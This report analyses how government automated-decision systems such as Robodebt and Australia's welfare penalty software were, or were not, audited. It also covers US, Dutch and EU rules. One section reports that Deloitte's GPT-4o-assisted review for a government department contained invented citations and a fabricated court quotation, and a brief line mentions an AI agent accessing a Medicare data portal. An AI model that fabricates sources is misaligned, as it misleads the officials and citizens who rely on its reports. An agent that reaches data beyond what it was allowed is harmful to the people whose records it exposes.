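The lawyers' 2014 advice, given before the scheme existed, was correct. The Department of Social Services was responsible for social security law and the Department of Human Services for payments. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, and the minister for social services agreed that the departments should work on the changes. Less than two weeks later, a draft of the budget proposal stated that no legislative change was required. A bill would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Royal Commission thought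 it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament.

The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in early 2017 without waiting for a formal referral. By then, newspapers had run many stories about wrong debts. DSS gave the investigators new advice from an in-house lawyer, which said that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. DSS did not include the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked specifically for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. That was untrue, because people had always been able to correct them.

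The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. It also found that one other official had engaged in corrupt conduct. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the Commission referred neither official to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

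The Ombudsman had doubts about the system's legality and had a draft passage on it, but left the question out of the published report. The Ombudsman said instead that the system produced accurate debts "based on the available information". In the woman's case, that information was a yearly total, which the software correctly divided by 26. The investigators had compared the system's rules with the department's understanding of the law, and both contained the same mistake.

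The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". This seems fair, though the departments bear more of the blame than the investigators they misled. The Ombudsman raised the issue again in 2018, but DHS persuaded the office to leave it out of a 2019 follow-up report.

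The Ombudsman could have run a small outcome audit without depending on anyone's legal advice, by picking averaged debts at random and asking employers for the payslips, which DHS had legal powers to obtain. If half the debts were wrong, the chance that five random ones would all be right is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

### Rulings that nobody published or appealed

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could re-examine the facts and replace the department's decision. The tribunal's first level sat in private, normally with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), written by a judge who was the tribunal's president at the time, describes what happened there.

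In 79% of the roughly 545 decisions on averaging between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the method's legal basis. People who appeal are probably more likely to have a good case, so this figure isn't an error rate for the whole scheme. But because the objection was to the method, a single well-reasoned decision should have been enough to make DHS stop and check.

In March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging a person's income could not by itself prove a debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It sent written submissions that skipped two of the questions, and did not attend. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal, yet the department went on averaging other people's income and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases.

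The department pointed out in its defence that tribunal members disagreed with one another. The usual way to settle such a disagreement is to appeal, and the second level of the tribunal usually published its decisions. In May 2018 an official recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Royal Commission found that staff never told the head of the department about these rulings, although the head had a legal duty to take account of relevant ones.

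An outside auditor could have learned a lot from these files without access to the software. Each one contained a debt, the person's evidence and an independent decision on whether the two matched. The auditor would only have needed to know that the decisions existed and have the power to read them.

### The courts, the refunds and the Royal Commission

Two women, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice. After receiving it, the government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

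The Federal Court's declaration was public, and the department could not treat it as one tribunal member's opinion. But it came almost five years after the first legal advice, and only because individuals were willing to sue. The Royal Commission later stressed the public interest role that legal aid commissions and community legal centres played during the scheme.

A class action followed. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose part of the case, the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Parliament was still dealing with payments to victims in September 2026, when it passed a bill about the settlement of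 a later class action, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

The Royal Commission, an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents before reporting on 7 July 2023. It came too late to stop the scheme, but it established what officials had known and concealed.

In its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Robodebt Royal Commission criticised four bodies for failing to hinder the scheme: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and an office that coordinates the government's legal services. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) is not among them, and the report's overview mentions no ANAO audit of Robodebt. The ANAO was well placed to do one, because the Auditor-General already had the information-gathering power that the commission asked Parliament to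 give the Ombudsman.

### A review of automated penalties

Australians who receive unemployment payments must usually look for work and attend appointments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who do not, which range from temporarily suspending payments to cancelling them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework, and Services Australia, the successor to DHS, makes the payments. The framework's IT system is almost entirely automated, and a review found it to be a global outlier, according to Brookes in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

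In 2024 DEWR began to suspend some of the most severe penalties because the IT system had many errors and did not properly implement social security policy. To find out whether the remaining penalties could lawfully continue, it commissioned a legal review and hired the consultancy Deloitte to carry out an assurance review of the system. Deloitte worked from December 2024 to June 2025 (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework assurance review final report*, 2025). Its fee was A$440,000, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

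Deloitte asked whether the rules in the software could be traced back to the law and to the department's policies. To trace one rule, a reviewer starts with the section of the statute, then finds the policy that interprets it, the business rule that turns the policy into instructions for programmers, the code that carries out the rule, and the test that confirms the code works. If an official *may* cancel a payment under the statute, the software has to stop and let an official decide. If the business rule is just "cancel", the code can break the law even if it passes every test.

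Robodebt had that kind of fault, so the question was worth asking. Deloitte could not provide assurance that the system reliably operated within the law, and found problems dating back to 2018, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* by the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS). ACOSS represents community welfare organisations and wants the framework abolished, but it quotes the review's finding that the system applied penalties "without sufficient safeguards".

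The failure to give assurance means that the department couldn't demonstrate that the penalties were right, not that most of them were wrong. DEWR says the review covered policy, business rules and IT, and does not mention a sample of jobseekers' cases, so the review was closer to a governance audit than to an outcome audit.

### References that did not exist

DEWR published the final report in the Australian winter of 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited more than a dozen works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to the news summary *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that on 27 August a DEWR official forwarded Deloitte a journalist's questions about the court cases cited in the report.

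In the corrected version, dated 26 September, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as part of its method. The model ran on the department's cloud account under the department's licence. Even so, Deloitte had not at first told the department that it had used AI, according to a newspaper story reposted by amediadragon (2025).

In a letter of apology to the head of DEWR, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* puts the refund at A$98,000, or 22% of the fee, which left the department paying about A$342,000. Deborah O'Neill, a senator from the governing Labor Party, had called for a full refund.

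Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter document accompanying the report, states that the corrections do not affect any finding or recommendation. Deloitte has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for the main finding, because whether a line of code matches a business rule depends on the department's files, not on academic literature. The claim is less convincing for any passage that relied on case law, since checking software against the law requires getting the law right. An independent repeat of the tracing exercise would settle the matter directly, but nobody appears to have published one.

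The central conclusion has better support from an investigation that Deloitte had nothing to do with.

### The Ombudsman's second chance

On 4 February 2025, after a complaint from ACOSS, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into whether the framework's cancellations were lawful, reasonable and fair. ACOSS (2025) welcomed the investigation and said it had opposed the framework since 2018.

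The Commonwealth Ombudsman published the first report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on 6 August. It explains that Parliament had given the agencies a new discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion. The Ombudsman found at least 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. Errors led the system to cancel another 45 people's payments after the agencies had announced a pause, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025).

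This time the Ombudsman ruled on whether the decisions themselves were legal, which makes this an outcome audit. It did not need a sample, because every cancellation of this kind had the same legal flaw. The finding does not show how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. Some would probably have lawfully lost them anyway.

When Parliament passed the legislation, it required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who deal with the system online. DEWR did not do so, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The Ombudsman wrote that the department appeared to have passed the risk of its cancellation decisions to jobseekers. DEWR and Services Australia accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, and DEWR also accepted those addressed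 to it in a second report on cancellations in December 2025, as DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) confirms.

In October 2026 DEWR confirmed that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week, with changes to the IT system and better training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). The 964 cancellations over 28 months average about 34 a month. If the numbers stay that low, one auditor could check the fix by reading every file to see whether an official had considered the case before the payment stopped.

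### What has changed by late 2026

The Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically about automation, but asked the government only to "consider" them. One was a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Publishing the averaging rule would have confirmed Whiteford's suspicion in 2017. The other was a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

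More than three years later, neither exists. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on the legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities, as something it had yet to develop.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess the risks before automating significant decisions and to let a human override high-risk ones. It would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit the systems. Such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

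Chaney's main example was aged care. She told Parliament that for most of a year, software determined how much support older people received at home, and staff could not override a result they believed was wrong (*No more Robodebt*, The Medical Republic, 2026). The government allowed overrides only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, and only for "clearly incorrect" results. She accepted that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent.

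The government has set up other bodies for different work. The AI Safety Institute, established in November 2025, tests the most advanced AI models. An AI Review Committee of experts from across government is meant to help the public service use AI and manage its risks. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the government had scrapped a promised AI advisory body. *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* (iTnews) reported that the government proposed the regulator in November after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, which is a different problem from a benefits office misapplying the law.

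The tribunal has changed more, with the Administrative Review Tribunal replacing the old one in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and it can send an important case to a senior panel whose decision other members must consider. Its president must also report recurring problems to ministers. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the administrative law system and had lost its funding in the same budget that created Robodebt. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on averaging by March 2017. That is likely, though he acknowledged that the department could still have tried to settle a case to avoid a ruling, as DHS did with Masterton.

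The information commissioner's office found that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions had disclosed it as required, according to MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026). From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must state what kinds of decisions computer programs make with people's personal information, if the decisions could significantly affect those people. The rule will help people find out that a system exists, but it doesn't require anyone to test the system.

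The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) appears to have published only one audit devoted to a single agency's AI, the February 2025 governance audit of the tax office. At the time, 56 government entities reported that they had adopted AI, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*, so the audit covered just under 2% of them. The ANAO also checks IT controls every year as part of its financial audits. IT controls accounted for 71% of the findings in its *Interim report key financial controls of major entities 2025–26*, which adds that the office continues to monitor the use of AI. These checks can reveal that too many people are able to change a system, but they would not have caught Robodebt's averaging, because it was part of the approved design.

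## What decided whether an audit took place

In most of the seven cases, someone had the legal power to audit the software long before an audit took place. The table compares what auditors could have examined, what prompted the first audits and how long they took.

| Case | What could be audited | What set the audit off | Who had the power | Did an audit test decisions? | From launch to first independent audit |
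|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: impact assessments | For example, benefit claims that software set aside | Peer review before launch, from Level II up; nothing afterwards | Federal Auditor General | No | Before launch, if a thorough peer review counts; none found after launch |
| United States: the April 2026 deadline | Safeguards for high-impact AI and the decisions it influences | The deadline required only reviews inside the agency | Inspectors general and the GAO | No | No audit required |
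| United States: inspectors general and the GAO | Tax examinations, loan files, medical notes | Requests from Congress and the auditors' own plans | Inspectors general and the GAO | No | About four years for the tax office's model for company returns |
| Netherlands: nine algorithms | Models, controls and past decisions | The audit office's own choice | Netherlands Court of Audit | No | Little more than two years at most for the COVID-19 support model; varies for the rest |
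| United Kingdom: benefit advances | Flagged requests, refusals and a random comparison sample | The yearly audit of accounts | National Audit Office | No, only the department's own analysis did | Two months to a first mention; no independent bias test in four and a half years |
| Netherlands: student grants | Scores, selections and home visits | Journalists' questions to students' lawyers | Data protection authority; DUO and the ministry hired the auditors | Yes, on who was selected | About 12 years |
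| Australia: Robodebt, then automated penalties | Debts and cancelled payments | News stories, then a welfare group's complaint | Commonwealth Ombudsman and the national audit office | Not in 2017; yes in 2025 | About two years, then about seven |

These seven cases show which conditions were in place when no audit followed, but they are too few to show how much any single condition matters. They are also not a random sample. Somebody had to write about each of them, so systems that nobody has ever looked at are missing.

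In both cases where an audit tested decisions, outside pressure came first. Where auditors chose the topic or followed a yearly routine, they examined controls or relied on the agency's figures. This may be because a complaint gives auditors an allegation to test, while auditors who start from a programme have no particular wrong decision to look for and begin with its policies. The pattern has exceptions. The Ombudsman first looked at Robodebt because of news stories too, but tested no debts, and the audit of Barcelona's employment agency grew out of a research project.

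### Known systems that nobody examined

An auditor can't choose a system to audit without knowing it exists, and the American and Dutch auditors both found that lists of systems were incomplete. But public knowledge of a system did little by itself to bring about an audit. The criteria for checking Dutch students had been public since 2012, newspapers covered Robodebt within two years of its launch, and Canada publishes its impact assessments.

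Governments put considerable effort into risk labels, but none of the audits in the table began because a system was labelled high-risk. The labels mostly determine how much checking an agency must do itself, although they also give auditors a shortlist of systems and a set of agency promises to test.

The labels can also miss simple software. Robodebt, the Australian penalties and the Dutch student profile all followed rules that people had written, and these are the cases in which courts or watchdogs found that agencies had broken the law. The American rules for high-impact AI would cover none of the three.

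### A duty to audit

The British auditors mentioned the benefit advances model just two months after the department began using it on new requests, because they already had to audit the department's accounts. But that duty covered whether the department had paid the right amounts, and it has not yet led the auditors to test the model for bias themselves.

None of the seven cases involves a standing duty to test whether a system's decisions are right. Canadian and American rules place their main duties on the agency that runs the system and let auditors decide whether to check.

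Publication mattered most in Australia, where the tribunal's rulings against averaging stayed private and a law firm's advice was never finalised. If either had been public, someone outside the department could have asked why it was still raising debts. But publishing a poor audit doesn't improve it, and ministers used the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend the scheme.

### Which AI records survive

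Missing records rarely stopped an audit from starting, but they limited what the auditor could test. The outcome audit of Dutch student grants was possible in 2024 only because DUO still had its files from 2014. The Dutch passport photo software doesn't log its results, and American veterans' hospitals don't mark the notes that a chatbot helped write.

In August 2026 the US National Archives, which sets the rules for keeping federal records, told agencies that using AI does not "in and of itself" create a record (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Each agency judges for itself whether a prompt, an output or a log is a record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, that depends on factors such as whether officials relied on the material in a decision, shared it, stored it in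 an agency system or need it to meet a legal obligation.

| Material | Status under the guidance | What an auditor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Output that an agency saves and uses in official business | Probably a record | Nothing until the retention period ends |
| Model or code written by or for the agency | Record | Nothing until the retention period ends |
| Answer that nobody acted on | Probably not a record | What the official saw and set aside |
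| Log that an employee keeps only for convenience | Probably not a record | The questions the official asked |
| AI draft that leads to a final document | Not a record, or one the agency may destroy once the final version exists | The changes the official made |
| Commercial software that the agency has not significantly modified | Not a record | The version that ran that day |

If the invented housing applicant had applied to an American agency, his score of 71 would probably be a record, because the agency used it to open an investigation and might need it in an appeal. The guidance is less clear about claims that scored 40 and went straight to payment. The five common uses the guidance lists are all tasks for a chatbot or similar tool: answering questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text.

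Suppose the official asked a chatbot to summarise the applicant's bank statements, and it counted a loan from his brother as income. Under the guidance, the official's reliance on the summary is a reason to keep it, but an agency has not necessarily "received" information that is only on an outside company's platform. If the official never saved the summary, an auditor would find the bank statements and the wrong refusal, but nothing to explain the mistake.

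An activity log becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. Until then, the agency may have no duty to keep it, so the log may be gone by the time an auditor needs it.

The National Archives has reasonable grounds for these distinctions. Officials have always been free to throw away rough notes, and an archive of every prompt would contain a lot of unneeded personal information. The National Archives also reminds agencies that their policies must make "proper scrutiny" by Congress possible and protect the rights of people affected, so an agency that wanted to keep more could justify it. But an agency keeps a report written with AI's help for as long as any other report, and "the fact that AI was used is secondary". That works for archivists, but an auditor who wants to sample AI-assisted decisions can't identify them unless the agency marks them for some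 other reason.

### Access through contracts

When an agency buys its software, an auditor's access can depend on what a purchasing officer wrote into a contract years earlier. An inspector general can subpoena a supplier's documents but can't get results from tests the supplier never ran.

For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose the purchases for variety, so the findings don't show how common each problem is. Two examples come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which has since retired both tools:

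- The agency bought a tool that helps to write disaster plans through an existing contract, because a new one would have taken too long. The terms did not let it require the supplier to test the tool after the award.
- The agency did not obtain certain data rights for a tool that assesses storm and other disaster damage from aerial images, so it could not share the results with other federal and state bodies.

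Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed found it hard to secure data rights and to decide how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at the government's standards institute told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests exist yet, so a contract can't just name one. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied required officials to write down what they had learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide prevention tool in January 2023 without recording any lessons, although it had several similar projects. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

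The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for the whole government, has since written a standard clause, in effect from 19 October 2026. Under the clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and can suspend use at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The supplier must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less reliable. These reports would tell an auditor when an earlier test result may be out of date, but only if the supplier notices the change and judges it material.

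Government assessments can also cover "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. An audit needs a criterion that two auditors would apply in the same way, and this one seems unlikely to qualify.

The clause's scope is a bigger limit. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies to large language models and products in which one is a material feature, if they handle government data. It doesn't cover conventional models that score tax returns or benefit claims. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to. The right to assess a model is also narrower than a right to examine the decisions officials made with it.

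Agencies could instead rely on what suppliers disclose about their own products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues tested how well this works for American state and local governments. They read 39 completed copies of a form of 23 open questions written by the GovAI Coalition, a network of public bodies that buy AI. Two researchers scored each form separately on a three-point scale, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed 19 suppliers and officials.

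Suppliers were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score for information on training data, and 21 reported no performance results at all. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Other suppliers gave a number that nobody could check, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No supplier reported results on a public dataset.

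The suppliers gave understandable reasons. They feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests, and some had built their product on another company's model and could not see its training data. The sample is small, and many of the products, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions, do not make decisions about people. Still, suppliers probably have at least as much reason to be guarded about a fraud-detection model. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation, and recommend combining it with independent audits, pilots or testing.

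A contract that lets someone test the system is more useful to an auditor than one that only gives the agency documents. Experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho suggested that such a test need not expose the supplier's code, and Canadian departments must already keep the right to test the proprietary software they buy.

### What the EU AI Act would change

The EU AI Act would create several of the missing conditions by law, but later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the problems to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The main dates, as of December 2026, are:

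- 2 December 2027 for new high-risk systems of the kinds that matter most here, including those used to decide on welfare benefits. The original date was 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use by then, according to the amended articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.
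- 31 December 2030 for parts of the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and asylum, if they were in use before 2 August 2027.

Suppose a ministry launches a benefit fraud model in November 2027. It has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design first. If it launches the same model in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day. The rule gives ministries a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off a redesign that would fix a known fault.

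Once the duties apply, Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, though other laws may require longer. Six months is short, since the audits in the table typically came years after launch. If DUO had deleted its records after six months, nobody in 2024 could have counted the people it selected in 2014.

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires a public authority to register its use of a high-risk system in an EU database before the use begins. This would have let an auditor find most of the risky systems missing from national lists. Someone refused a benefit could also look up the software there, but entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control, including those for visa decisions, are in a section the public can't see.

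Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. They notify the national supervisor of the result, and a summary goes into the database. Like Canada's impact assessment, this is a self-assessment.

The provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must also check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses in government, including welfare, Article 43 lets the provider do this without an outside body. A ministry that builds its own model is both provider and user, so it could complete every check before launch without anyone independent examining the system.

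The EU AI Act gives national supervisors strong powers. Article 74 gives them full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can demand the source code if other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation and ask for a technical test if the documentation is not enough. EU product law requires supervisors to carry out checks on an "adequate scale" but doesn't give a number. A supervisor could comply with a handful of document checks a year, and the Act does not require it to sample past decisions and count the mistakes.

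The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably exclude DUO's points table and the Dutch housing benefit rules. A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt from the duties if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. This exemption resembles the American argument about a "principal basis", but it never applies to a system that profiles people, so a system that gives individual applicants a fraud score should still be covered.

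One of the July amendments could help sooner. It extends a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to organisations that use AI. They can rely on it only when the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union gives risk scores for permit applications as an example. The amendment alone would not have given DUO the data on origin it lacked, because someone still has to collect such data or link it from elsewhere.

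### The case for auditing only a few systems

An official could accept all of this and still defend auditing few systems. Auditors have to choose which systems to examine, most systems are minor, and an agency that might be audited next year has a reason to be careful now. Tax offices similarly inspect a small share of returns and expect the possibility of inspection to keep other taxpayers honest.

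Many government AI systems don't need an outcome audit, so a low audit rate across all systems is not a scandal in itself. American agencies labelled only 445 of their 3,611 AI uses high-impact. Even if they should have labelled twice as many, three-quarters of the uses would need no outcome audit. In the Dutch survey, about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal work.

The argument about deterrence is harder to support. An agency that thinks only about cost will be careful if

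*p* × *d* × *L* > *S*

where *p* is the chance of an audit in a given year, *d* is the chance that the audit would detect the carelessness, *L* is what being caught would cost the agency, and *S* is what it saves each year by being careless. In the Netherlands, three audits a year among 120 AI systems in regular use would make *p* 2.5%. Suppose that skipping bias tests saves €50,000 a year and an audit has an even chance of noticing. Then

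*L* > €50,000 ÷ (0.025 × 0.5) = €4 million

If the auditors only check policies, they will probably notice a missing document but not a wrong decision. With a 5% chance of detection, the cost of being caught would have to exceed €40 million.

Officials also care about their careers, which a critical report can damage, but the formal consequences in these cases were mild. All six Dutch algorithms that failed their audit stayed in use, and American inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them. The large payments to Dutch students and Robodebt's victims came out of public money years after the decisions, following court cases and reporting by journalists.

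For selective auditing to deter carelessness, auditors would need a nearly complete list of systems, and every system that could do serious harm, including simple ones, would need a real chance of being selected. The audits would have to test what agencies might neglect, and someone would have to face consequences for a bad result. The cases only partly meet these conditions. The Dutch auditors, for example, chose their systems well but did not test decisions.

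If the prospect of an audit deterred agencies from neglecting their systems, the systems most likely to be audited should be in good order. Six of the nine that the Dutch audit office picked were not, but this is weak evidence against deterrence, because before 2021 agencies had little reason to expect such an audit, and the office was looking for weak systems. The American tax office is a better test. Auditors reported on its AI in May 2025 and March 2026, yet in September 2026 they found no testing documents for four of the five uses they checked. Some of those gaps may date from before the earlier audits, but the agency had had time to fill them.

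The clearest sign of agencies changing course in advance came at the American deadline, when the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses and the Labor Department said it had paused or stopped any that fell short. Both were responding to a fixed date that applied to every high-impact system, rather than to a small chance of an audit. Other agencies posted no update by that date.

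Auditors would have better evidence for the defence if, besides the systems they pick for risk, they drew some at random each year from a list that includes simple rules. The British benefits department and the American tax office already use random samples of claims and returns to find out what their own selection misses. If auditors tested 30 randomly chosen systems and found no serious fault in any, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the systems on the list had one. No auditor in the seven cases has done this, so nobody knows whether unaudited systems are in better or worse condition than audited ones.

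## Who paid for the audits and who did the work

Money for the outcome audits in these cases came from three sources. The Dutch education agency DUO presumably paid for the count of student home visits, the federal budget funds Australia's Ombudsman, and an EU research programme supported the audit of Barcelona's employment agency. None of the money came through a national audit office, although these offices generally have the strongest rights to see government records.

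Whoever pays for an audit often chooses its topic and sometimes decides whether anyone else can read the result. The table shows how this usually works in the countries covered here.

| Who pays | Who chooses the topic | Who can cut the money | Who can keep the report from the public | Skills the money usually buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, through the national audit office | The auditors, sometimes at parliament's request | Parliament, often on the finance ministry's advice | Usually nobody outside the office | Public finance, law and procedures |
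| The audited agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, unless parliament or a freedom of information law forces it to publish | Whatever the agency agrees to buy, including statistics |
| Government, through a regulator or ombudsman | The regulator, often after a complaint | Government and parliament | Usually nobody outside the regulator | Law and investigation |
| Charities, research funds and universities | The researchers, within the funder's conditions | The funder, when the grant ends | Usually nobody, but an agency can refuse to provide data | Statistics and computer science |
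| Newsrooms | Editors | Owners | Editors, for example on legal advice | Finding sources, sometimes data analysis |

An agency that pays for its own audit can avoid bad news by asking narrow questions, though the agencies in the two clearest cases did get bad news. Deloitte told the Australian employment department that it could not give assurance about the penalties system, and Algorithm Audit's figures on DUO were worse than the ones DUO had already apologised for. But both agencies were in trouble before they hired anyone. An agency under no such pressure can skip the audit or withhold the report, and outsiders would never learn of it, so the published cases probably make agency-funded audits look better than they are.

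Conditions on the research funding limited the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so it did not cover, for example, whether the agency followed the law. The journalists in the DUO case had no access to DUO's records, but their reporting led the ministry and DUO to pay for audits by people who did.

National audit offices have the most freedom to choose their topics. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) invited public comments on its plans in March and April, and the Auditor-General makes the final choice, according to its *Draft 2026–27 Annual Audit Work Program* (2026). ANAO's *Services Australia* lists the lawfulness of decisions among the main risks at the agency that pays benefits. ANAO has also announced an audit of how that agency manages automated decisions. The proposed criteria, in *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, cover oversight, selected projects,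 transparency and quality assurance, but do not specify whether the auditors will recheck any decisions.

### Money, independence and skills at national audit offices

The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports national audit offices around the world, surveys them every three years. Its *Institutional Capacities* (2023) draws on self-reports from 166 offices.

| Answer | Share of offices |
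|---|---|
| Has enough money | 53% |
| Has adequate staff | 37% |
| Has full access to the information it needs | 46% |
| Government has interfered with its budget | 44% |
| Has faced severe interference in choosing audits | 15% |
| Has no freedom to publish its reports | 14% |

Interference with an audit office's budget includes cutting its budget request, holding back payments and releasing funds late. Only 20% of the offices send their budget straight to parliament. Another 74% must first send it to the finance ministry, which they may need to audit. *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence*, which uses the same survey, argues that such indirect pressure deserves more attention because most offices face little obstruction in their formal audit work.

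OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) reports that audit offices' independence declined for the third survey in a row. The latest fall was only one point on a 100-point index. Access to information has worsened much more since 2017, when 70% of offices reported full access.

These worldwide figures probably overstate the problem in the five countries with cases here, because offices in liberal democracies and richer countries reported more freedom and better resources. Offices range from fewer than ten employees to more than 5,000, according to UN DESA's *Supreme audit institutions and the 2030 Agenda* (2025). One thorough audit of a fraud model could take an office of ten a third of its year.

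Among audit offices with enough money, 60% considered their staff adequate in both numbers and skills, compared with 10% of those without. Some well-funded offices still fall short, partly because many offices cannot set their own terms for hiring and pay. In IDI's *SAI Strategic Management is evolving through continued support* (SAI stands for supreme audit institution, or national audit office), only 64% of offices fully control recruitment and 49% fully control pay. Most follow public sector pay scales, which makes it harder to compete with private firms. Just 41% have a plan for building digital skills, and 39% have practices for keeping staff and planning for their replacement.

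In the World Bank's 2021 index, 22 of 118 countries fully met the criteria for letting the audit office manage its own staffing, according to OECD/IDI. The bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions The State of Independence 2023* (2026) also lists bureaucratic obstacles to hiring and keeping skilled people.

### Which offices have audited algorithms

Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, reviewed what national audit offices had published on the subject and found that few had audited algorithms. Several of the best-known reports are about strategy. The European Court of Auditors examined how well the European Commission had supported the development of AI, and the UK's National Audit Office looked at the government's plans for adopting it, so neither report shows whether a model treated a benefit claimant fairly.

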